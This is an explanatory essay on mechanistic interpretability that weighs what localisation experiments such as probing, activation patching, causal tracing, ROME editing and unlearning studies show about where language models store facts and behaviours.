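# Limits of localisation in interpretability: what a component that changes a behaviour does and does not explain

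## What it means to locate a behaviour inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Developers design the training, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so researchers have to recover it afterwards. A common first step is localisation, which means finding a part of the network on which a behaviour or a piece of information depends. Such a part is called a component, and it can be anything researchers can single out, from one neuron to a whole layer.

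Researchers can usually locate a behaviour inside a model well before they can explain it. They can find a component that, when altered, makes a language model refuse harmless requests or place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, without knowing how the model arrives at a refusal or retrieves a city. How much the finding helps to explain the behaviour depends on the experiment behind it, and researchers use the word "locate" for quite different experiments.

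In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trace efforts to locate behaviours inside neural networks to 1986, when Rumelhart and his co-authors published the backpropagation algorithm. They also inspected every weight and activation of a small network and labelled the rule that each neuron encoded. Networks soon became too large to inspect this way. By the late 2010s the standard tool was a classifier trained on a network's internal values, which finds correlations. Around 2017 and 2018 researchers began to alter those values and observe the effect on the output. Vig and colleagues popularised this approach in 2020 with a method that scored neurons and attention heads by causal importance.

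### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it, so that after the last layer the vector at a position is a sum:

final stream = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

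Each token enters the model as a vector called its embedding. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns weights to the tokens so far and copies over a weighted mixture of information from their positions, so the last word of a sentence can depend on a name near the beginning. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. The model then converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities.

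Because the stream is a sum, each component adds its own contribution to the logits, apart from a rescaling step. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give this as a reason to measure effects by the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Probabilities are a worse measure because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the logit's starting value.

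The numbers that a component produces on a given input are its activation, written h below. An activation is a vector. A direction is another vector v in the same space, and the projection of h on v is a single number that measures how far h points in that direction. A neuron is a direction along one of the coordinate axes. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that networks do not divide naturally along the lines of their architecture, since single neurons and single attention heads respond to several unrelated things. Studying groups of neurons instead is difficult, because a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups. Researchers therefore have to guess what kind of part is worth locating before they can localise a behaviour.

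### Probing, ablation, patching and steering

Probing leaves the model alone. A researcher runs the model on many labelled texts, records h at some layer, and trains a small classifier (the probe) on the recordings:

p(label) = σ(w·h + c)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training the probe sets w and c. If the probe does well on texts it was not trained on, the activation contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

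Ablation interferes with the run. The researcher overwrites a component's activation and measures how much some score of the output, m, changes. Mueller and colleagues write this indirect effect of a component z on an input x as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where z₁ is the value that z takes naturally and "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes. The replacement z₂ can be zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its activation on some other input. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, so Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the average to it, and prefer an activation from another input to both. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the main argument for that preference, which is due to Chan and colleagues: zeros and averages alike push the model too far from any activation it could actually have. Damage to the output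 may then reflect the strangeness of the replacement and have little to do with the behaviour under study.

Activation patching is the controlled version of the same manoeuvre. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The model first processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. It then processes a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". In the third run it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation of one component with the stored clean one. If LD stands for the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", the score of the component is

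restoration = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it brought back the clean answer in full. Researchers usually repeat the third run for every component in turn and plot the scores.

Patching also works in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising and the second noising. Denoising shows which activations suffice to restore a behaviour, and noising shows which activations the model needs in order to maintain it. These labels have since found their way into software. The *reward-lens* (2026) library, a toolkit for studying the models that score chatbot answers during training, offers both directions as settings, marked "necessity" and "sufficiency", and lists zero ablation separately as measuring the effect of removal. (In its normalisation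 a 1 means that the patch wiped out the model's preference, so a high score there records destruction where Zhang and Nanda's records repair.)

The components that patching identifies depend on which two prompts are compared. Heimersheim and Nanda show this by pairing "The Colosseum is in" with different prompts. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" isolates the components that handle the landmark, while pairing it with the same sentence in Italian isolates those that handle the language of the text. If one prompt calls for the city and the other for the country, patching isolates the components that determine which fact is recalled. Patching does not reveal the processing that both prompts share, such as recognising an English sentence or predicting that a place name comes next.

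The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods: swapping the key words for similar ones, as above, and adding heavy random noise to their embeddings. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, patching groups of neighbouring MLP layers gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with word swaps. Across group sizes, it was two to five times higher with noise. They also compared the methods in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier worked out by hand which attention heads do this. When effects were scored by probability, word swaps found one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output and neither of the two that detect the repeated name, while noise found none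 of the first group and one of the second. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never normally enters, but offer only tentative evidence for this. They do not call the noise results illusory, and for some arithmetic tasks in another model, word swaps gave the more sharply localised results. Still, the differences show that which components appear important depends partly on the corruption method, not only on the model.

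A patch can raise the restoration score without restoring the behaviour. Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that damages the model so that it favours neither answer moves the difference from −3 to 0, which gives a restoration score of one half. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the two logits separately.

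Steering adds a chosen direction to the activation while the model runs:

h → h + αv

Patching inserts an activation that the model itself produced on some prompt. In steering, the experimenter chooses the direction of the change to the activations and its strength, α. The result shows how the later layers respond to that change, whether or not the model would ever generate it.

### Sufficient and necessary components

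Whether a component suffices for a behaviour and whether the behaviour needs it sound like two ways of asking the same thing. A small calculation shows that they are not. Suppose that two attention heads each produce one number, a and b, and that the rest of the model turns them into a logit difference. On the clean prompt a = b = 1, and on the corrupted prompt a = b = 0. The table gives the result of working on a alone, for three ways in which the model might combine the numbers. (The corrupted value happens to be 0, so zero ablation and noising coincide.)

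| Logit difference | Clean run | Corrupted run | Clean a patched into corrupted run | a ablated in clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4·max(a, b) | 4 | 0 | 4: restores all 4 points | 4: loses none |
| 4·min(a, b) | 4 | 0 | 0: restores none | 0: loses all 4 points |
| 2a + 2b | 4 | 0 | 2: restores 2 points | 2: loses 2 points |

With the maximum, a is sufficient and unnecessary. A researcher who only denoises will report that this head carries the whole behaviour, and a colleague who only ablates will report that it carries none of it. With the minimum they swap reports. Both have measured correctly. In general, for an output f(a, b), denoising measures f(1,0) − f(0,0) and ablation measures f(1,1) − f(0,1), and the two agree only if

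f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0

that is, if a and b do not interact. The sum in the last row meets this condition. The maximum gives −4 and the minimum gives +4.

Replacing a with its average adds further confusion. If clean and corrupted prompts are equally common, the average is 0.5, a value that neither prompt produces. In the clean run, this replacement doesn't change the output under the maximum but lowers it by 2 points under the minimum. In the second case, the head looks half as important as it is, even though the behaviour disappears without it.

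Both patterns occur in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda, who describe them as OR and AND gates, associate the first with components that work in parallel, such as redundant heads, and the second with components that depend on one another in series. Redundancy can also appear only after a component is removed. In the name-completion task, ablating one of the heads that copy the correct name causes a backup head to start copying it instead. This compensation is usually partial. In one study they cite, later components replaced about 70% of the ablated component's contribution, so the experiment showed only about 30% of its actual effect.

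Heimersheim and Nanda's other example, which concerns depth, is a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early attention head and a later neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron fires on the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head leaves "Peace" corrupted and restoring "Peace" leaves the head's output corrupted. But restoring the neuron is enough only because its clean activation already contains the result of the upstream computation. In the extreme case, patching in the whole final residual stream restores any behaviour perfectly without locating it. A high restoration score late in the network is therefore easy to get, and Heimersheim and Nanda interpret it as evidence of a cross-section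 through the circuit (the set of components and connections that carries out the computation).

Mueller and colleagues quote David Lewis's 1973 account, in which an event E depends causally on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Denoising tests the first condition, sufficiency, and noising tests the second, necessity. In the max model, *a* is sufficient but not necessary, and in the min model it is necessary but not sufficient. A paper that reports only one of these findings therefore leaves the other open.

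### Four claims and what supports them

Statements of the form "the behaviour is located here" can mean at least four things, each stronger than the one before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplies a scale for grading them. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, divides causal questions into three levels:

- Association, P(y | x): how likely is y, given that we see x? What does a symptom tell us about a disease?
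- Intervention, P(y | do(x), z): how likely is y if we make x happen and then observe z? Will aspirin cure my headache?
- Counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′): given that x′ and y′ actually happened, how likely is it that y would have happened had x been the case? Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

No amount of information from one level is enough to answer a question at a higher one. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still describes the levels as seeing, doing and imagining. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to interpretability in *Position*, and the grading below largely follows them.

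| Claim | Experiment that supports it | Pearl's level |
|---|---|---|
| The information can be read here | Probing | Association |
| Changing this changes the behaviour | Patching in either direction, ablation, steering | Intervention |
| The model normally relies on this | Noising on ordinary inputs, with checks for backups | Counterfactual |
| This set of parts is the whole computation | Ablating everything outside the set on varied inputs, plus tests of each part's role | Counterfactual, for every part |

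A successful probe supports only the claim that information can be read from a particular place in a model. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an early language model. A linear probe can read parts of speech from its activations with over 97% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that probes of similar capacity also do well on randomly assigned labels, so some of that accuracy may come from the probe itself. Elazar and colleagues then removed the information that such probes exploit and found that BERT predicted words about as well as before, so the model seems hardly to have used that information for that task. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) find the same distinction in neuroscience and philosophy. An internal state may carry information, and may hold it in a format that other parts of the system could use, without influencing what the system does. Linear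 probes test for the first two properties but not for influence.

**Changing this changes the behaviour.** Any of the interventions can support this claim, and it is the one that defines a handle: a component whose manipulation reliably changes a behaviour under stated conditions, with no claim about how the model normally produces that behaviour. The conditions belong to the definition. Joshi and colleagues take refusal as their example. An experiment that induces refusals by overwriting activations licenses the statement that intervening here changes refusal on the tested prompts. It does not license calling the component "the refusal mechanism", nor the expectation that the effect will survive a new kind of attack on the model. They too use the term "control handle", for what patching and steering identify. (Their "sufficient" is looser than Heimersheim and Nanda's, since it covers any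 intervention that shifts the output on average. The stricter sense, of restoring a particular behaviour, is more useful, because almost any large disturbance shifts the output somehow.)

A component that can be used to change a behaviour may be all that somebody needs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, *or* to accomplish other practical goals. Such a component can help accomplish a practical goal while contributing almost nothing to predicting the network's behaviour.

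**The model normally relies on this.** Testing this claim means starting from an ordinary run and finding out what the output would have been if the component had not done what it did. Denoising cannot do this because it starts from a corrupted prompt, and steering cannot because it adds something the run did not produce. Noising can, within limits. A drop in performance is evidence of reliance if the replacement activation is realistic, but the absence of a drop proves little. In the max example, ablating either a or b alone loses no points, while ablating both loses all 4. The model relies on the pair, but a search that tests one component at a time would wrongly rule out both.

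Researchers dispute whether noising reaches Pearl's counterfactual level. Pearl places counterfactuals beyond the reach of experiments because nobody can re-run a trial on patients who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it. With a network, however, a researcher can hold the weights, the prompt and any random seed fixed and repeat the identical run with one activation changed. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the small-scale variables of a network, unlike those of brains or economies, can be measured and manipulated with perfect precision. Joshi and colleagues nonetheless class ordinary patching as intervention. They argue that a proper counterfactual takes three steps: infer the background conditions of the actual run, change the variable, and work out the consequences with those conditions held fixed. In their view, patching performs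 only the change, because it comes without a structural model that specifies what to hold fixed.

This objection looks too strict for statements about activations, because the prompt, the weights and the seed are the only background conditions, and the forward pass computes the consequences. It has more force when results are averaged or when claims are about concepts. Patching results are usually averages (Zhang and Nanda's, for the name task, cover 500 prompts), and an average can hide prompts on which the component does nothing. Researchers also rarely limit their claims to activations. "The model would have complied had it not recognised the request as harmful" is a counterfactual about a concept, and nobody can test it without knowing which activations carry the concept and what values they would take in its absence. Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of interpretability papers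 often suggests stronger claims of this kind than the experiments support.

**This set of parts is the whole computation.** *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit as a subset of the model's computational graph that can by itself fully recreate the model's input-output behaviour. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. An incomplete circuit can pass this test if the prompts vary too little. In the max model, suppose the proposed circuit is head a alone, with b held at 0. The circuit outputs 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, as the full model does. Only a prompt with a = 0 and b = 1 reveals the difference, because there the model outputs 4 and the circuit outputs 0. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a narrow range of prompts for finding a circuit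 and a wide one, which varies everything the hypothesis mentions, for confirming it. A circuit also still passes if ten heads that do nothing are added to it, and researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest set.

Identifying every component a model uses for a behaviour, and no others, does not explain what those components do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* distinguishes the circuit from the mechanistic explanation, a humanly understandable algorithm that accounts for the computation, and formally defines only the circuit. For the rest of this argument, a complete circuit is one that includes everything the model uses for the behaviour and comes with an explanation of what each part does.

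Causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues develop, turns the second requirement into a test. The researcher writes down a simple high-level model of the computation, matches its variables to components of the network, swaps activations between inputs, and checks whether the network's output changes as the simple model predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two agree. Suppose a researcher sees the max model's outputs on its clean and corrupted prompts and proposes that it outputs 4 when a *and* b are both 1. This rule involves the right components and correctly predicts both outputs. But when the researcher swaps a between the two prompts, the rule predicts 0 each time and the network outputs 4 each time. Over the four possible pairings of prompts (two of which pair a prompt with itself and change nothing), the rule's accuracy is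 50%, compared with 100% for the rule "a *or* b".

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a high-level model exactly abstracts the network if the two agree on 100% of swaps. Even then, the result covers only the inputs and variables that the researcher chose to swap. For large language models, the paper describes approximate abstraction as the realistic aim, which leaves open how much the high-level model can disagree with the network and still explain it.

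## What a successful edit shows about where a behaviour is stored

Researchers often check a localisation by editing the part they have found, but a successful edit does not show that this part stored the original behaviour. Tests have shown that an edit can succeed just as well in a layer that contributed little to the original answer, and sometimes in components chosen at random. If changing one layer's weights makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris, the old answer, Seattle, may still have been stored elsewhere. Early work on factual knowledge in language models, which preceded these tests, relied on successful edits to infer where facts were stored.

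### Causal tracing

The inference goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls a fact about a named subject. Their method, causal tracing, is denoising activation patching with random noise as the corruption. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", the researcher adds noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowers the probability of "Seattle". The noise has three times the spread of the model's embeddings. The researcher then repeats the noisy run, but restores one activation, at one layer and one token position, to its clean value and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

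For the correct answer o, the two quantities of interest are

total effect = P(o | clean) − P(o | noised)

indirect effect = P(o | noised, one activation restored) − P(o | noised)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a late activation at the end of the prompt recovered much of this, as expected, because the model has nearly finished computing its answer by then. More surprisingly, restoring an earlier state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. MLP outputs accounted for most of the effect at that position, where restoring them recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve properties of the subject and that attention heads later move the result to the end of the prompt.

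This is the mid-layer peak that almost disappeared when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by swapping words instead of adding noise.

### ROME

To test their account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), based on it. An MLP layer has two weight matrices. ROME treats the second, W, as a memory that pairs keys with values. The key k is the activation between the two matrices, and the value v = Wk is what the layer adds to the residual stream. Editing the model to output Paris as the Space Needle's location takes three steps.

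The first step finds the subject's key, k\*. The researcher runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the activation at the last token of the name. The second step finds a new value, v\*. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it at that position. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The third step changes W so that k\* produces v\*:

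W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C records how keys vary together in ordinary text (Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia). Multiplying both sides by an arbitrary key k shows what the formula does:

W_new k = Wk + s(k)·(v\* − Wk\*), where s(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

For the Space Needle itself, s = 1, so the layer outputs exactly v\*. For a key unrelated to k\*, s is close to 0 and the output hardly changes.

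ROME worked well on CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and prompts about similar subjects. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in practically all cases, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer also inserted the false fact every time, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4%.

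Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and token positions. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and its effect generalised best around layer 18, within the range they had identified by causal tracing. They took this to confirm that middle MLP layers store the facts.

The second step of the recipe already gives some reason for doubt. The search for v\* doesn't use any information about how the model arrived at "Seattle". It looks for any output that makes the later layers produce "Paris", and it could find one in a layer that played no part in producing "Seattle".

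### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues had compared averages. Over many facts, tracing effects and edit success both peak in the middle layers, but that can happen even if the two never agree on a particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked facts one at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. They traced each fact and then edited it with ROME at nine different layers. They measured success by how much of the possible gain in probability the false answer achieved:

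rewrite score = (P_after(false) − P_before(false)) / (1 − P_before(false))

If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, editing layer 6 should work best on facts with a strong trace at layer 6. But the correlation between trace strength and edit success at that layer was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts also had their strongest traces well outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target, yet edits in that range changed them easily.

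Hase and colleagues then used regressions to measure how much of the variance in edit success they could predict from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, and from both together. They repeated this for other editing methods and problems, including erasing a fact. The table gives some of the R² values, where 1 means perfect prediction.

| Editing problem and method | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
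|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact, ROME | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| Insert a false fact, fine-tune one layer | 0.756 | 0.062 | 0.758 |
| Erase the fact, ROME | 0.857 | 0.019 | 0.858 |
| Fact Forcing, fine-tune one layer | 0.697 | 0.104 | 0.724 |
| Fact Forcing, fine-tune five layers | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28, so tracing had little variation left to predict. In the first row, most of the 0.947 of variance that the choice of layer explains probably reflects the drop at layer 28, where the edit acts on the subject's position too late for any attention head to carry the result to the end of the prompt. But these uniformly high scores cannot fully explain why tracing predicted so little. On paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 0.279 of the variance, and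 adding the tracing effect raised this only to 0.303.

The result also did not depend on facts being spread over many layers. For the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, tracing added 0.002 to the R² for ROME. Locating facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them did not predict edit success any better.

Fact Forcing is the variant in which tracing and editing are partly related. The researcher adds the same noise to the subject as in causal tracing, then trains the weights until the model gives the correct answer despite the noise. The edit has no practical use in itself, but Hase and colleagues designed it to match the tracing experiment. In both, the information about the subject is missing and the intervention has to supply it. With fine-tuning, tracing added about 0.03 to the R², a small but statistically clear gain. Even here, always editing an early-to-middle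 layer works better than using the traces to choose a layer.

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing measures where activations carry a fact during a run, rather than where changing the weights will best alter the answer. They do not conclude that it is wrong about where information sits, and they credit it with pointing to the last token of the subject, which is a better place to edit than other tokens. They suggest, as an explanation, that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what five or ten others have contributed.

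Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If they were right, an edit to a middle layer would succeed whether or not the fact had been stored there, so its success could not confirm the fact's location.

### Truthfulness in randomly chosen heads

The same problem appears more starkly with a different behaviour and much smaller components. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) started from inference-time intervention, a method by Li and colleagues that makes a model more truthful by steering a few attention heads. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

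The method first trains a probe on each head to tell truthful answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each selected head h it then computes a direction u_h, the average activation on truthful answers minus the average on false ones, and adds a multiple of it while the model writes:

o_h → o_h + α σ_h u_h

Here o_h is the head's output, σ_h is the spread of its activations along u_h, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit is heuristic because the method doesn't check whether u_h is the best direction for changing the model's answers. Wang and Veitch applied it to the 16 selected heads and to 16 random sets of 16 heads. They scored each edited model on the product of truthfulness and informativeness, since a model that never commits to an answer is truthful but uninformative. Editing the selected heads worked far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and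 editing the random sets often had no noticeable effect.

This result is weaker evidence that truthfulness is stored in the selected heads than it looks, because the probes and the directions come from the same activations. A head on which the probe fails will also yield a noisy direction, so the edit may fail there even if the head does store truthfulness. To separate the two possibilities, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit that each set of heads allows.

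They built it by training. Each example consists of a question x, a truthful answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻. Let π₀ be the original model's probabilities and π the edited model's. The shift in favour of the truthful answer is

R = log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

and training minimises the sum of (R − 1/(2τ))² over all examples. This objective, known as IPO, asks for a fixed shift and no more. With the values of τ that Wang and Veitch tried, the target for R lay between 1 and 5, so the odds of the truthful answer had to rise by a factor of about 3 to 150.

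To confine the edit to certain heads, they trained only a small addition to the output of each attention layer:

r_new = r_original + ⟨a, o⟩ · Σ_h W_h b_h

In this formula, r is the residual stream after the attention layer, o is the list of all head outputs in the layer, and W_h is the matrix that maps head h's output into the stream. The trained vector b_h serves as the steering direction for head h, and the number ⟨a, o⟩ sets its strength at each token. Setting b_h to zero for every head outside the chosen set restricts the edit to that set.

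With this optimised edit, the 16 selected heads made the model about as truthful and informative as the same training applied to all heads. Random sets of 16 often did just as well, including the sets that had failed under the heuristic edit. Wang and Veitch then edited a single head at a time. Of 24 heads sampled at random, 5 each matched the results of training all heads, and none of the 5 had an accurate probe.

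The edits are somewhat less local than "a single head" suggests, because only b, which controls where the edit writes, is restricted to one head. The vector a still covers all 32 heads in the layer, so the strength of an edit that writes through one head can depend on the activity of the other 31.

The single-head experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much evidence a successful edit provides. If 5 in every 24 heads suffice, about 210 of the 1,024 would, though with so small a sample anything from 70 to 430 is plausible. Finding one of them narrows the search for "the truthfulness head", if there is one, from 1,024 candidates to a couple of hundred. A successful edit to a set of 16 heads narrows the search even less, because randomly chosen sets often succeed too.

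Editing the probe-selected heads gave slightly better results only on multiple-choice questions, where the test compares the model's probabilities for fixed answers instead of judging what it writes. Wang and Veitch accept that these heads may matter for what the model "knows", but they do not consider the difference rigorous evidence.

### Installing a behaviour without finding it

Some things in a language model may still be localised, despite the results of these experiments. Suppose that three components, A, B and C, each add a number to the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Paris", and that C alone stores the fact. Their contributions are 0, 0 and 4 on the clean prompt, and all 0 on a corrupted prompt. The table compares tracing and ablation with a trained edit that adds −8 to the output of one component.

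| Component | Restoration when patched into the corrupted run | Logit difference after ablation | Logit difference after the trained edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| B | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −4 |

Suppose a model has three components that write to the same sum, and only one of them stores a particular fact. Tracing and ablation both identify that component, but a trained edit to any of the three can change the output from "Seattle" to "Paris", because their outputs are added together. Edit success therefore has no correlation with the tracing score, and editing a random component works as well as editing the one that stores the fact. Hase and colleagues found this same pattern, as did Wang and Veitch, so their results cannot show whether a model spreads a behaviour widely or keeps it in a single place.

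Wang and Veitch therefore overreach when they say that, on the narrowest reading of their results, truthfulness "does not appear to be localizable". But they are right to conclude more broadly that a successful edit does not by itself show that the edited place encoded the behaviour. An optimiser with labelled examples can create a new influence on the output at many places, perhaps through a pathway that is dormant when the model runs normally.

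Layer order matters in a real transformer, unlike in a plain sum, because later layers process what earlier ones write, and swapping layers around badly damages a model. Hase and colleagues admit that this makes their own explanation surprising. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows, however, that the rank-one matrix ROME adds to the weights can be used to identify the edited layer.

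An edit can "install" a behaviour without containing all the knowledge that the behaviour draws on. A single-head edit in Wang and Veitch's experiment has 128 trained numbers in b and 4,096 in a, which is very little room for the answers to hundreds of questions, and they tested it on questions outside the training set. The edit probably shifts the model towards answers it could already produce, and the knowledge behind those answers could be stored anywhere in the model.

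### Removing knowledge

In the example, ablation can only remove something, so it separates C from the other two components. An edit at A that outweighs the fact leaves the 4 points from C intact, and undoing the edit brings "Seattle" back. Location should therefore matter more for unlearning (making a model lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest) than for inserting a new answer.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (*Mechanistic Unlearning*, 2024; ICML 2025) use this difference to answer Hase and colleagues, distinguishing two ways of localising a fact. Causal tracing and similar methods score components by their effect on the output, so they favour those that turn a fact into an answer. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the MLP layers that first add the fact to the model's representation of the subject, a step they call fact lookup. For 1,567 athletes and their sports, they trained probes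 at every layer and chose the layers where probe accuracy rises steeply. CounterFact's answers are too varied for such probes, so for that dataset they traced which MLP layers feed the components that write the answer.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give false sports for 16 or 64 athletes, training only the components identified by each localisation method. On multiple-choice questions, a format not used in training, edits to the fact-lookup layers produced the new answer over 40% more accurately than edits to any other choice of components. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. As much as 63% of the forgotten facts came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup layers.

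These comparisons include randomly chosen MLP layers, so the benefit does not come merely from editing fewer weights or from editing MLPs. But the evidence for it is narrow. When the task was to reassign all the players of one sport to golf, most choices of component did about equally well. The retraining test was informative only for the athletes, because none of the edited models relearned much on CounterFact. Guo and colleagues also report that probes can still recover the original sport from the early layers after other edits, but much less well after theirs. This evidence is less independent than the retraining test because they used probes to choose which layers to edit.

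In these experiments, no one knew for certain where the model stored a fact. Two later studies solved this problem by inserting facts at known locations in the model.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 90% of a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. They then taught each model the remaining 10% by changing only a random tenth of its value vectors (the rows of the second MLP matrix, each of which the layer can add to the residual stream). Finally, they tried to remove that 10% of the material by changing either the same vectors or a different random tenth.

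Using the true location instead of a random one made no measurable difference to unlearning. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the trade-off between forgetting and retention, every p-value was above 0.3. For example, with one common method on the 8-billion-parameter model, the trade-off score was 0.619 for the true location and 0.625 for the random one. Five training runs per condition could miss a small benefit, but the average differences on this score never exceeded 0.018. Lee and colleagues also tested three existing localisation methods on models trained in the usual way, and all three did worse than a random choice of vectors.

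This result reproduces the toy example in a real model. Lee and colleagues had confined the training on those facts to known weights, and changing other weights suppressed the facts just as well. This directly confirms that a successful edit elsewhere does not refute localisation. But they tested the models only straight after unlearning. They did not retrain the models to see whether the facts came back, which is the test where Guo and colleagues had found the largest benefit.

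In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning methods change the weights that hold the target data. They injected invented personal data, such as email addresses and phone numbers, into known individual weights chosen at random in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They then ran three leading unlearning methods and checked which weights each had changed. Their precision score is the probability that a weight holding the target data shows stronger signs of modification than a weight that does not, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while a comparison method that received the true locations scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well as the comparison method, with slightly more damage to the model's general abilities.

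The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it on personal data from other profiles and then asking for each forgotten address up to 200 times. Models edited with the informed method leaked the fewest addresses. Those edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, the two methods presented as localising before they edit, leaked large numbers. However, SimNPO protected phone numbers and driver's licences as well as the informed method did.

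Boglioni and colleagues take the email result as evidence that precise targeting makes unlearning more robust. It may be, but their informed method differs from SimNPO in its training objective as well as its location, and their main comparison does not run the same algorithm on a random set of weights of equal size. Lee and colleagues included that control but did not test an attack. An experiment with both the control and a relearning attack would show whether location itself protects against relearning. Until someone runs one, the main support for that claim comes from Guo and colleagues' experiments with athletes.

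Direct ablation is stronger evidence for a localisation than retraining, because retraining can use labelled examples to build a substitute for the original mechanism. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) locates individual vectors in the weights that encode concrete concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely alter these vectors and mostly suppress them while the model runs. Ablating the vectors removes the associated knowledge and makes it harder to extract by adversarial prompting. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that ablating a few attention heads removes whole capabilities.

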